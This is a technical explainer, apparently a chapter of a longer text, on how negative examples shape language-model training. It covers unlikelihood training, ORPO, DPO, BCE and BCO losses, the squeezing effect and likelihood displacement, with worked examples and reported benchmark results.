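SFT on a correct response directly penalises at most one token of a wrong response, the first token where the two differ. Training on a negative example, which is a wrong response the model is trained to make less likely, can penalise every token in it. Methods that use negative examples differ in how strongly they penalise each token and in how they treat the opening that the wrong response shares with the correct one.

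### Penalising single tokens

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. When a conventionally trained model always chose the likeliest next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Their method, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

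$$\text{loss} = -\log p_t - \alpha \log(1 - p_c)$$

Here t is the correct next token, c is a token the model should avoid, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A step of size s changes the logits as follows:

$$\Delta z_c = -s\,(1+\alpha)\,p_c, \qquad \Delta z_t = s\,(1 - m\,p_t), \qquad \Delta z_i = -s\,m\,p_i, \qquad m = 1 - \alpha\,\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

The third formula applies to all other tokens. With α = 0, the update is the same as in SFT. With α = 1, the penalised token's logit falls twice as far, and if that token's probability is above one half, m is negative and every other logit goes up.

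The model that nearly always misreads the problem about Natalia's clips shows what this can do. In the last column below, training also penalises "×", with α = 1 and s = 1:

| Next token | Before | After one SFT step | After one step with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "/" (correct) | 0.01 | 0.057 | 0.081 |
| "×" (penalised) | 0.90 | 0.770 | 0.410 |
| "−" | 0.09 | 0.173 | 0.509 |

The penalty more than halves the probability of doubling, but most of the probability "×" loses goes to "−", which is also wrong and is now the most likely token. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises unlikelihood training for this, and adds that a token on the list of negatives may not become less likely, because of the other tokens on the list. Here too, when training penalises both "×" and "−", the probability of "−" still rises to 0.47 in the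 first step.

*Straight to the Gradient* (2021) objects to how the penalty affects the correct token. The gradient on that token should shrink towards zero as the model learns, but when α = 1 and the penalised token's probability is above one half, the gradient grows as the correct token becomes likelier. The objection is only to the gradient's size, since training raises the correct token's logit in every case.

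Unlikelihood training was not designed for wrong solutions and does not extend to them easily. Welleck and colleagues never listed the correct token as a negative, so the two terms of the loss could not push the same token in opposite directions. But most tokens in a wrong solution are not themselves wrong. Suppose training raises the likelihood of the whole correct response and penalises every token of the wrong one. A token with probability p in their shared prefix then gets an upward push of 1 − p from the correct response and a downward push of αp from the wrong one. With α = 1, every prefix token with a probability above one half is pushed down overall, and at p = 0.9 the downward push is nine times as strong as the upward one.

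Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, try to spare such tokens. Their model writes a solution, and then an instruction that would make it reason badly on that problem. For each token of the solution, they compare the probability that a frozen copy of the model gives it with and without the instruction:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{G}{2 - p}, \qquad G = \max(0,\; p_{\text{careless}} - p_{\text{normal}})$$

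If the instruction raises the probability of "×" after "48" from 0.25 to 0.60, G is 0.35. For "In May she sold", which the model would write either way, G is close to zero. The fraction also keeps the penalty finite when the model is nearly certain of a token, whereas −log(1 − p) grows without limit as p approaches 1. On seven mathematics tests, Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters gained an average of 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 points, respectively. The method never checks answers, so these gains come from avoiding tokens that a careless version of the model favours, whether or not the solution was wrong.

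### Penalising whole responses

Most later methods lower the log-likelihood of the complete wrong response. For a pair of responses, one training step then moves the parameters in the direction

$$a\,\nabla_\theta \log P(y^+ \mid x) - b\,\nabla_\theta \log P(y^- \mid x)$$

where a and b are weights that depend on the method and are never negative. Splitting both responses at the fork gives

$$(a-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log P(h \mid x) + a\,\nabla_\theta \log P(s^+ \mid h, x) - b\,\nabla_\theta \log P(s^- \mid h, x)$$

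The shared prefix h gets a net weight of a − b. SFT has a = 1 and b = 0, so the prefix gets the full upward push and the wrong ending gets no direct push.

ORPO, the method of Hong and colleagues, keeps the SFT loss and adds a penalty based on odds:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \bar{P}(y^+) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y^+)}{\text{odds}(y^-)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{\bar{P}(y)}{1 - \bar{P}(y)}$$

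The bar marks a typical probability per token, the exponential of the average log-likelihood. Working out the gradient gives the weights

$$a = 1 + \frac{\lambda\delta}{1-\bar{P}(y^+)}, \qquad b = \frac{\lambda\delta}{1-\bar{P}(y^-)}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\text{odds}(y^-)}{\text{odds}(y^+) + \text{odds}(y^-)}$$

The penalty is strongest when the wrong response is more likely than the correct one, and it weakens as the correct one becomes relatively more likely. The denominators amplify the gradient when a response is likely, since 1/(1 − P) grows as the response's probability P rises. Hong and colleagues write the reverse, that the denominators amplify the gradient when a response is unlikely.

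ORPO does little to reduce the upward push on the shared prefix. Suppose both responses have the same length and a typical token probability of 0.6, and λ is 0.2, the value Hong and colleagues used for Llama-2. Then a is 1.25 and b is 0.25, so the prefix gets a net weight of exactly 1, as in SFT. The wrong ending is pushed down a fifth as strongly as the correct ending is pushed up. The whole wrong response becomes less likely only if this downward push is enough to outweigh the gain in the prefix.

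The method did well in chat. After training with it on paired replies, the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 beat a reference model in 71.8% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 48.4% after SFT and 50.6% after SFT followed by DPO. However, these preferences don't measure how many mistakes the replies contained. The baselines may also have been poor. With the same recipe, Llama-2 produced text that Hong and colleagues could not evaluate, both after SFT and after DPO.

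### Why the shared prefix cancels under DPO

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big)$$

With β as the constant in the implicit reward, the weights are

$$a = b = \beta\,\sigma\big(r(y^-) - r(y^+)\big)$$

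Because a equals b, the two gradients on the shared prefix cancel exactly throughout training. The remaining gradients push the correct ending up and the wrong one down with equal weight. This weight starts at half of β and shrinks as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, it falls to about an eighth of β once the margin has widened by 20. Rafailov and colleagues found this decrease important because training without it could make the model degenerate.

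In an earlier example, SFT raised the probability of the shared prefix from 0.10 to 0.40, and the wrong response ending in 144 became almost three times as likely. If the prefix had stayed at 0.10 and the probabilities of the endings given the prefix had changed by the same amounts, that response would have fallen from 0.05 to 0.035. The correct response would have risen from 0.03 to only 0.05, instead of 0.20.

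Whether this works better than SFT depends on how often the other openings lead to the right answer. If they do so 60% of the time, accuracy rises from 57% to 59%, whereas SFT lowered it to 56%. If they do so only 20% of the time, accuracy reaches 23%, compared with 32% under SFT. Keeping the prefix from becoming more likely removes one cause of pull-up, but it also prevents a useful shift towards a good opening.

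The cancellation applies only to the direct push on tokens before the two answers diverge. Training on the endings can still change the prefix's probability through the shared parameters. After the answers diverge, the pushes on matching words do not cancel exactly, because the words follow different text. In a dataset with many pairs per problem, an opening can also appear in more correct solutions than wrong ones. DPO then raises its probability on balance, which is desirable if the opening leads to better answers.

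### Adding a likelihood term

DPO rewards a wider gap, and the gap can widen even while the correct response becomes less likely. Pang and colleagues saw this happen with school mathematics and added a term that directly raises the correct solution:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big) - \alpha\,\frac{\log P(y^+ \mid x)}{\text{number of tokens in } y^+}$$

The extra term adds α divided by the solution's length to a, so the shared prefix's probability rises again, but gently. Pang and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0.1. For a 200-token solution, the prefix gets a weight of 0.005, while the DPO part starts with a weight of 0.05 on each ending. The DPO weight falls to 0.005 only when the margin has widened by about 29.

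All the runs below started from Llama-2-70B-chat:

| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 65.2% |
| The same, with twice as many solutions | 66.9% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO plus the likelihood term | 73.1% |
| The same, with twice as many pairs | 74.8% |

Training with the combined loss made the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely, whereas SFT had made both more likely. Training on pairs uses twice as many solutions as SFT, but the additional text does not fully explain the extra accuracy, because SFT on twice as many correct solutions gained less than two points.

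DPO alone did worse than SFT, even though it used the same wrong solutions as the best run. So negative examples helped here only when combined with a term that kept the correct solutions likely. Running SFT before DPO did not have the same effect and gave the lowest score of any trained model. Pang and colleagues repeated their method for three more rounds, generating new solutions with the updated model each time, and reached 81.6%.

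### Judging each response separately

Lin and Han argue that a mathematical answer is right or wrong, so training should not merely rank one response above another. They use a binary cross-entropy (BCE) loss, which treats the implicit reward as the score of a classifier:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^+)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-r(y^-)\big)$$

The first term is Reward-SFT, their positive-only loss. The second pushes the wrong response down, and the weights no longer have to match:

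$$a = \beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(r(y^+))\big), \qquad b = \beta\,\sigma(r(y^-)), \qquad a - b = \beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(r(y^+)) - \sigma(r(y^-))\big)$$

Before training, both rewards are zero, both weights are half of β, and the shared prefix cancels. Later it cancels only if the two rewards are equal and opposite. The table gives the weights as multiples of β:

| Reward of correct response | Reward of wrong response | DPO, on each ending | BCE, on correct ending | BCE, on wrong ending | BCE, on shared prefix |
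|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.73 | −0.61 |
| −1 | −4 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.02 | +0.71 |

In the third row, pull-up has made both responses more likely. This shared rise doesn't affect the DPO loss, but BCE pushes the wrong response down hard, including the opening it shares with the correct one. In the fourth row, both responses have become less likely, and BCE pushes the opening back up. BCE therefore counters any large shift away from the starting model that both responses share, whether up or down.

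Lin and Han's best results came from a variant called BCO, which subtracts a threshold δ from both rewards:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - \delta\big) - \log \sigma\big(-(r(y^-) - \delta)\big)$$

*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced the threshold δ for data without pairs, such as separate collections of thumbs-up and thumbs-down replies. It derives the threshold by treating the classifier loss as an upper bound on the DPO loss. For a single pair, the gap between the two losses is smallest when δ is halfway between the two responses' rewards. In practice, δ is halfway between the average rewards of good and bad responses, and training updates it as a moving average.

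Lin and Han value the threshold because it keeps the gradient from fading. With rewards of 2 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5, the weight on each ending is 0.18β, compared with 0.05β under DPO. But when a pair's midpoint equals the threshold, its two weights are again equal, so the gradients on its shared prefix cancel. If all pairs drift upwards together, the threshold rises with them, and the loss stops counteracting the rise. For such pairs, BCO behaves like a version of DPO whose gradient fades more slowly, and it loses the protection against pull-up that BCE provides.

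Lin and Han describe their method as surgery, in which opposing gradients leave the shared prefix unchanged and training affects only the tokens where the solutions differ. This description holds for DPO throughout, for BCO on a typical pair, and for BCE only while the rewards balance.

### What the wrong solutions added

Lin and Han trained Qwen3-8B with each of these losses on the same corrected solutions. The accuracies are averages over six mathematics tests:

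| Loss | Uses wrong solutions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 46.8% |
| Reward-SFT | No | 45.3% |
| SFT | No | 50.5% |
| DPO | Yes | 46.9% |
| BCE | Yes | 51.5% |
| BCO | Yes | 52.1% |

DPO again gained almost nothing from wrong solutions, though the same solutions helped under another loss. Moving from Reward-SFT to BCE adds only the negative term and raises accuracy by 6.2 points, so it is the cleanest test of how much wrong solutions help.

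Even this comparison leaves several explanations open. The negative term pushes down the wrong endings, as intended, but when both rewards have risen, it also pushes down the shared prefix. This lowers the reward of the correct solution. Because the positive term weakens as that reward grows, the lower reward keeps it stronger, so the model may improve partly by learning more from the correct solutions. This explanation is more plausible because Reward-SFT does unusually badly for a loss trained on these solutions. The negative term might also help just by adding training on the model's own text. Running BCE with wrong solutions taken from other problems would show whether the particular mistakes matter. Luck in a single training run may also have contributed.

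Compared with plain SFT on the same corrections, the gain shrinks to 1.0 points for BCE and 1.6 for BCO. BCO did better than SFT on four of the six tests and worse on AIME24 and Minerva. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average rose from 19.9% to 20.7%. SFT and BCO used different learning rates, so the loss was not the only difference.

The choice of correct solutions mattered more. With 2,000 pairs, BCO scored 49.0% when the correct solutions were edited versions of the model's own attempts. When they were complete solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 44.1%, which was below the starting point. When Lin and Han skipped the filter that removes heavily rewritten solutions, BCO on 4,000 pairs scored 50.2%, slightly less than SFT on filtered solutions.

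They also tried DPO combined with SFT, a recipe similar to the one that worked so well for Pang and colleagues. It scored 24.6% on AIME24, 18.9% on AIME25 and 66.5% on AMC23. In the same comparison, BCO scored 26.0%, 19.3% and 67.0%, which match the figures from the run with 2,000 pairs. Each difference between the methods is less than half a problem, so the results give no real reason to prefer either one. Both methods use the wrong solutions and also give the correct ones some separate support.

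### Subtracting a model trained on wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret used negative examples without pushing anything down. To choose among the options in a test question, they took the log-likelihood of each under the copy of Mistral-7B trained on correct answers and subtracted its log-likelihood under the copy trained on wrong ones:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log P_{\text{trained on correct}}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{trained on wrong}}(y \mid x)$$

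On ARC, the original model chose the right answer 60% of the time, the copy trained on correct answers 66%, and the combination 81%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation for a short text, the figures were 83%, 85% and 96%.

The improvement came suddenly. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers took only eight more updates and added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one. The combination worked about as well with the original model in place of the copy trained on correct answers. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the necessary knowledge, since a few hundred wrong answers could hardly have taught it the science.

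Part of the gain may simply come from correcting for how common a phrase is. Any language model gives a common phrase such as "a leaf" a high likelihood, whether or not the phrase answers the question. Subtracting one copy's log-likelihood from the other's removes the part that both copies give to the phrase itself. In one control run that supports this explanation, the second copy learned to answer science questions with unrelated text from HellaSwag. That text contained no information about mistakes in science, but the combination still reached 70%, more than SFT alone.

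Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that their combined model cannot easily generate answers. A difference of log-likelihoods can rank four given options, but absurd text that both copies give a very low probability might also score well. They tested the model only on multiple-choice questions, so their results show that training on wrong answers can make a model much better at recognising near misses, but not whether it would write fewer of them.

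### Near misses as training data

The same experiments compared different kinds of wrong answer. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", where the correct answer is "table salt", the second copy learned one of these:

- another option for the same question, such as "salt water"
- an answer to a different science question, such as "reduce the energy requirements"
- text from another test, such as "is playing the piano"

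Plausible wrong answers helped most as negative examples, answers to other science questions helped less, and unrelated text helped least. This makes sense if the aim is to separate the correct answer from its closest competitors. The model was never likely to choose unrelated text such as "is playing the piano", so learning to avoid it removes few mistakes.

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* carried the idea over to written solutions. Its authors used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to produce convincing errors. A solution with a wrong final answer earned the highest reward, with a bonus for reasoning that looked sound to a second model, and a solution in the wrong format earned a penalty. They then ran DPO on three models that had already had reinforcement learning, with correct solutions as the preferred responses. The figures are averages over seven tests, five of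 them in mathematics:

| Rejected solutions used in DPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reinforcement learning only) | 39.4% | 32.1% | 24.5% |
| Ordinary wrong solutions | 38.9% | 28.3% | 24.0% |
| Plausible wrong solutions | 39.9% | 32.7% | 24.8% |

Ordinary wrong solutions lowered the average for all three models, while plausible ones raised it by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03%, which these averages do not support. The gains were also uneven. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 11.0% to 14.7% on AIME24, a difference of about one problem, but lost one to two points on two other mathematics tests.

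These results support choosing wrong solutions carefully more strongly than they support using them at all. In a further run, the reward no longer required the final answer to be wrong, so some of the rejected solutions could be correct. DPO then lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 33.3% to 27.0%. When the rejected solutions were all plausible but wrong, DPO raised the average to 34.5%, a gain about one-fifth the size of that loss.

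Near misses might also help because, when a wrong solution shares a long opening with the correct one, the gradients for that opening cancel and DPO acts only on what follows. If the two solutions differ from the first sentence onward, DPO also penalises any sound steps in the wrong one. This can only partly explain the results, because the plausible errors came from a different model than the correct solutions and may not have shared their openings.

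### Learning only from failures

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested penalising wrong answers without training on correct ones. In their form of reinforcement learning, the model writes solutions, a checker marks them, and training raises the probability of correct ones and lowers that of wrong ones. They tested these two parts of training separately on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote eight solutions to each of 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. One run trained only on the correct solutions, and another only penalised the wrong ones.

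Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts:

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (PPO, a standard method) | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |

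When the model had one attempt at each problem, penalising wrong solutions worked about as well as reinforcing correct ones. It was slightly better on MATH and slightly worse on AIME 2025 and AMC23. When the model had many attempts, penalising wrong solutions was clearly better, because the model kept a wider range of solutions. The best compromise was to do both but give correct solutions a tenth of the weight of wrong ones, which reached 76.6% on MATH with one attempt and 96.7% with 256.

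These differences are surprising because, in theory, the two halves, reinforcing correct samples and penalising wrong ones, make exactly the same change to the parameters on average. As in the earlier argument about on-policy training, this is because correct and wrong samples contribute equal and opposite gradients on average. For example, at one token in the model that nearly always doubles, penalising the log-likelihood of a sampled "×" raises the logit of "−" by 0.09. But the model also sometimes samples "−", and penalising it lowers that logit by 0.91. Averaged over all samples, the logit of "−" falls by 0.0009, that of "×" falls by 0.009, and that of "/" rises by 0.0099. Training only on sampled solutions that continue with "/" gives the same three averages.

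The difference in results must therefore come from how training estimates this gradient, for example by using only eight samples per problem and making several updates on each batch. When all eight solutions are correct, the positive half still reinforces those particular texts, while the negative half makes no change to the model. Zhu and colleagues see this as one reason why training on wrong solutions preserves variety.

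They also point to the size of the push on each token. Their analysis uses a loss based on the probability of a sampled token instead of its logarithm. The table compares how strongly different penalties lower the logit of a token in a wrong response, before any weight for the response as a whole:

| Penalty based on | Token at 0.01 | Token at 0.50 | Token at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
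| Log-likelihood (ORPO, DPO, BCE, BCO) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Probability (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Bounded unlikelihood (Pei and colleagues, before the gate) | 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Unlikelihood training pushes hardest on tokens the model is sure of, which are mostly ordinary words. Penalties on the log-likelihood leave those almost untouched and push hardest on tokens that were already improbable. The other two concentrate on tokens the model is undecided about, where a fork is most likely. Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to PPO, but PPO divides each token's probability by the probability it had when the model wrote the sample, so the first update on a sampled token follows the second row of the table, not the third.

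Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models. A second experiment suggests that penalising wrong answers relies on abilities the model already has. They trained Qwen3-4B with its extended reasoning mode switched off. Training on correct solutions did not improve the model, while penalising wrong ones raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scored with the mode on.

Penalising mistakes teaches a model what to avoid, but a weaker model that almost never finds the right continuation by itself learns far more per step from an example of that continuation. In the clips example, the correct token starts at 1%. Its logit rises by about 0.01 in an average step of either kind of reinforcement, and by 0.99 in a single step of SFT on a correct solution from elsewhere.

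## What can go wrong when wrong answers are pushed down?

Penalising a wrong response lowers its probability but does not determine which responses become more likely instead. Often these are the ones the model already favoured, even if they are also wrong. Correct responses can become less likely too, either because of how the softmax works at a single token or because they resemble the penalised response.

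### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland call the softmax problem the squeezing effect. Take a model that usually misreads the problem about Natalia's clips. After "In May she sold 48", it gives "×" a probability of 0.90, the correct "/" 0.09 and "−" 0.01. Suppose the negative example is a solution that subtracts, so training lowers the log-probability of "−". The update is that of SFT with every sign reversed:

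$$\Delta z_n = -s\,(1 - p_n), \qquad \Delta z_i = +s\,p_i \ \text{ for every other token } i$$

Here n is the penalised token. One step with s = 1 has this effect:

| Next token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "×" (wrong) | 0.90 | +0.90 | 0.956 |
| "/" (correct) | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.043 |
| "−" (wrong, penalised) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The logit of the correct token, "/", went up, but the logit of "×" went up ten times as much, so "/" lost more than half its probability. The penalised token could lose at most one percentage point, so most of the probability "×" gained came from "/", and training against one wrong answer made wrong answers more likely overall.

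For a small step, the change in another token's log-probability is

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx s\left(p_i + p_n - \sum_j p_j^2\right)$$

This is the earlier formula for SFT with its sign reversed. A token now loses probability if its own probability plus the penalised token's is less than the chance that two independent draws give the same token. In the example, that chance is about 0.82 and the sum for "/" is 0.10, so "/" loses probability.

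For a simple classifier, Ren and Sutherland prove that the penalised output always loses probability and that the most likely of the other outputs always gains it. They describe the other effects as trends. Unlikely outputs tend to lose probability, and the effect tends to be stronger when the model strongly favours a few outputs or when the penalised output was already unlikely.

### Why unlikely errors are the worst to penalise

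A penalised token's logit falls most when the token is unlikely, by almost the full step size, but such a token has almost no probability to lose. Almost all of the favourite's gain must therefore come from other tokens. Penalising the favourite is much safer. Its probability is never smaller than the sum of squares in the formula, so with a small step no other token loses probability. In the example, penalising "×" instead of "−" lowers "×" from 0.90 to 0.88 and raises "/" from 0.09 to 0.107.

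Ren and Sutherland saw the same contrast in a simulated classifier with 50 classes. When they penalised the most likely class, its probability went to the other likely classes and the rest hardly changed. When they penalised a class with a probability of about one in 100,000, the probability of the most likely class rose sharply and all the others fell, including some that had been fairly likely.

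This is one reason to use on-policy negative examples. The model in the clips problem writes "×" ninety times as often as "−", so penalising its own mistakes mostly means penalising "×". Averaged over all its samples, penalising only the wrong ones raises the logit of "/" by about 0.08 and lowers that of "×" by about as much. Wrong solutions from another source might all contain "−" instead.

*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that penalising errors can do harm even in reinforcement learning, where the samples are usually on-policy. In its account, the penalty raises the logits of other tokens in proportion to their own probabilities, which makes rare but valid lines of reasoning less likely. By the formula above, this happens when the penalised error is unlikely and another token dominates, but not when the error is the most likely token. When Zhu and colleagues trained only on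 wrong samples, the model kept more variety than when they trained on correct ones, which suggests that this loss of rare reasoning is far from inevitable.

### Where the probability went during DPO

Ren and Sutherland also ran DPO on their small chat models, using preferred and rejected replies from fixed datasets. Nearly all the replies they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. The preferred replies' probabilities fell more slowly than those of the rejected replies, and in some runs they rose at first. The longer a model had been trained with SFT beforehand, the faster all these probabilities fell during DPO.

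To find the missing probability, they gave the model the actual text of each preferred reply up to each position and recorded the log-probability of the likeliest next token. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, while SFT had raised the log-likelihood of the preferred replies from about −130 to −90. The rise shows that the model assigned much more probability to the likeliest token at each position. Because each token was predicted from the words of the preferred reply and not from the previous likeliest token, the tokens don't form a text the model would write.

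When the model's most likely token is also the token in the preferred reply, it adds the same amount to both totals. The growing gap between the totals must therefore come from positions where the two tokens differ, which is where the model had most to learn from the preferred reply. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the growing certainty also explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

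The squeezing effect cannot act in this simple form at the fork. There, DPO raises the correct token and lowers the wrong one in the same context, and the pushes on all other logits cancel. In the example, one step with s = 1 would raise the probability of "/" from 0.09 to 0.21. Squeezing requires positions that only the rejected reply reaches, such as those after the fork, and its effects must then spread through the shared parameters to reach other replies. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation and leave the interaction of the two pushes to future work. They did find evidence of spreading, since rephrasings of the rejected replies lost probability faster than rephrasings of the preferred ones, although DPO trained on neither.

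### Making wrong replies more likely first

If penalising unlikely replies does the damage, one remedy is to make them likelier before penalising them. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected replies, and then ordinary DPO. They tested this on Qwen1.5-1.8B with 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, and had two other models compare its answers to 1,000 new prompts with those of a model that had SFT on preferred replies only:

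| Epochs of DPO | Win rate judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo | Win rate judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the model trained on both kinds of reply was slightly worse, as expected. After DPO, both judges rated it better, though they differed widely on how much. The probability of other replies also fell more slowly during DPO, and the probability of the model's most likely tokens rose less.

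SFT on both kinds of reply also used twice as much text, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of making the rejected replies more likely. Training the comparison model on a second set of good replies would have separated the two explanations. Ordinary DPO was still useful without the remedy, despite squeezing. After four epochs, the ordinary DPO model beat its own SFT-only version in 67% and 64% of comparisons.

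*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) later tested the remedy on Pythia-410M with the same dataset and found that it did not stop preferred replies from becoming less likely. Their log-likelihood fell by 12.2 with the remedy and 11.9 without it, although unrelated replies fell less with the remedy. The remedy may therefore have improved the answers in the earlier experiment by preserving alternatives to the preferred reply, not by making that reply more likely.

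### Weakening the penalty as training goes on

Mouiche and Bahi instead reduce the penalty once a rejected reply has become unlikely. They multiply the rejected reply's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a gate:

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(\bar{P}(y^-) - 0.10)\big)$$

The bar again marks a typical probability per token. At 0.20 the gate is almost fully open, at 0.10 it halves the penalty, and at 0.02 it removes about 98% of it. The gate also makes the loss treat the margin as smaller than it is, so training keeps pushing up the preferred reply for longer. The table shows changes in log-likelihood on Pythia-410M:

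| Method | Margin | Preferred replies | Unrelated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| SFT on both replies, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| DPO with the gate | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

DPO produced the widest margin and did the most damage, so a wide margin alone is a poor sign of success. The gate fixed most of the damage, but so did Cal-DPO, an older method that steers the implicit rewards towards fixed targets. Limiting how far the rewards can drift may therefore matter more than detecting unlikely replies.

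The same idea has worked for models that describe images. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, weakened the penalty on unlikely negative examples and drew most of those examples from the model itself. On MMBench, a test of image understanding, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 86.2% after SFT, 84.9% after DPO and 89.6% with their method. Their method also changed the SFT stage, so the weaker penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

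Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, put a floor under the preferred response. They point out that driving the rejected response's probability to zero is enough to minimise the DPO loss, whatever happens to the preferred one. In the loss, they therefore replace the rejected response's probability with a mixture of its current and starting values. If training on a single pair never increases the loss, then

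$$\frac{P(y^+)}{\lambda P(y^-) + (1-\lambda) P_{\text{start}}(y^-)} \ \ge\ \frac{P_{\text{start}}(y^+)}{P_{\text{start}}(y^-)}$$

The denominator on the left is always at least (1 − λ) times the rejected response's starting probability. The preferred response therefore always keeps at least 1 − λ of its own starting probability, or half if λ is 0.5. This guarantee does not carry over directly to real training, which uses many pairs that affect one another.

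Cho and colleagues also criticise the remedy of adding a likelihood term to DPO. They argue that, with common settings, this term is at least ten times as strong as the DPO part and can pull the model far from its starting point. This criticism does not apply to Pang and colleagues' version, which divides the term by the solution's length and so keeps it much weaker than the DPO part at the start of training.

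A preferred response that starts to become less likely under DPO rarely recovers. According to *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch kept falling in each of the next three. The figure was 4.21% with the paper's own loss, SquaredPO, which pulls a response back more strongly the further it falls. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where penalties magnify the model's errors fastest. It proposes an optimiser that avoids regions where the curvature is high.

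### Pull-up in reverse

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the drop in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement." They consider it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. They attribute it mainly to similarity between the preferred and dispreferred responses, which also drives pull-up.

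The connection is exact for a small step. Write g+ and g− for the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. Training on the correct response changes the wrong one's log-likelihood in proportion to g+ · g−. Penalising the wrong response changes the correct one's in proportion to −g+ · g−. If a right answer lifts a similar wrong answer, penalising the wrong answer therefore drags the right one down by the same amount. DPO does both at once, so

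$$\Delta \log P(y^+ \mid x) \ \propto\ \lVert g^+ \rVert^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-$$

The correct response becomes less likely if the overlap between the two responses' gradients is larger than the squared norm of the correct response's gradient. This can happen only if the wrong response has the larger gradient, which it often does when it is longer or less likely than the correct one. A wrong response that is both similar to the correct one and unlikely can therefore cause this drop.

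When a wrong solution closely resembles the correct one, DPO is particularly likely to make the words they share after the fork less likely in both. Suppose both solutions to the clips problem contain "so the total is", and the model gives "total" a probability of 0.95 in the correct solution and 0.90 in the wrong one. DPO pushes the word's logit up by 0.05 in the correct solution and down by 0.10 in the wrong one. If the model treats the two contexts as nearly identical, the word becomes less likely in both. In *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) saw correct responses become less likely in this way when they ran DPO on pairs of software commands that differed in only a few tokens.

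### From "No" to "Yes"

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even when each response is a single token. A model's last layer stores a vector for every token, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector and a hidden vector that represents the context. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Any other token whose vector points in that direction also gets a higher logit.

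In the invented example below, the model should prefer "No" to "Never". The difference between their vectors is (1, 1), and training takes one step in that direction:

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| "Never" (rejected) | (−2, 0) | −2 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| "Yes" | (1, 1) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Because "Never" is more negative than "No", moving away from it means moving towards "Yes". Real training also changes the tokens' own vectors, which helps make "No" more likely.

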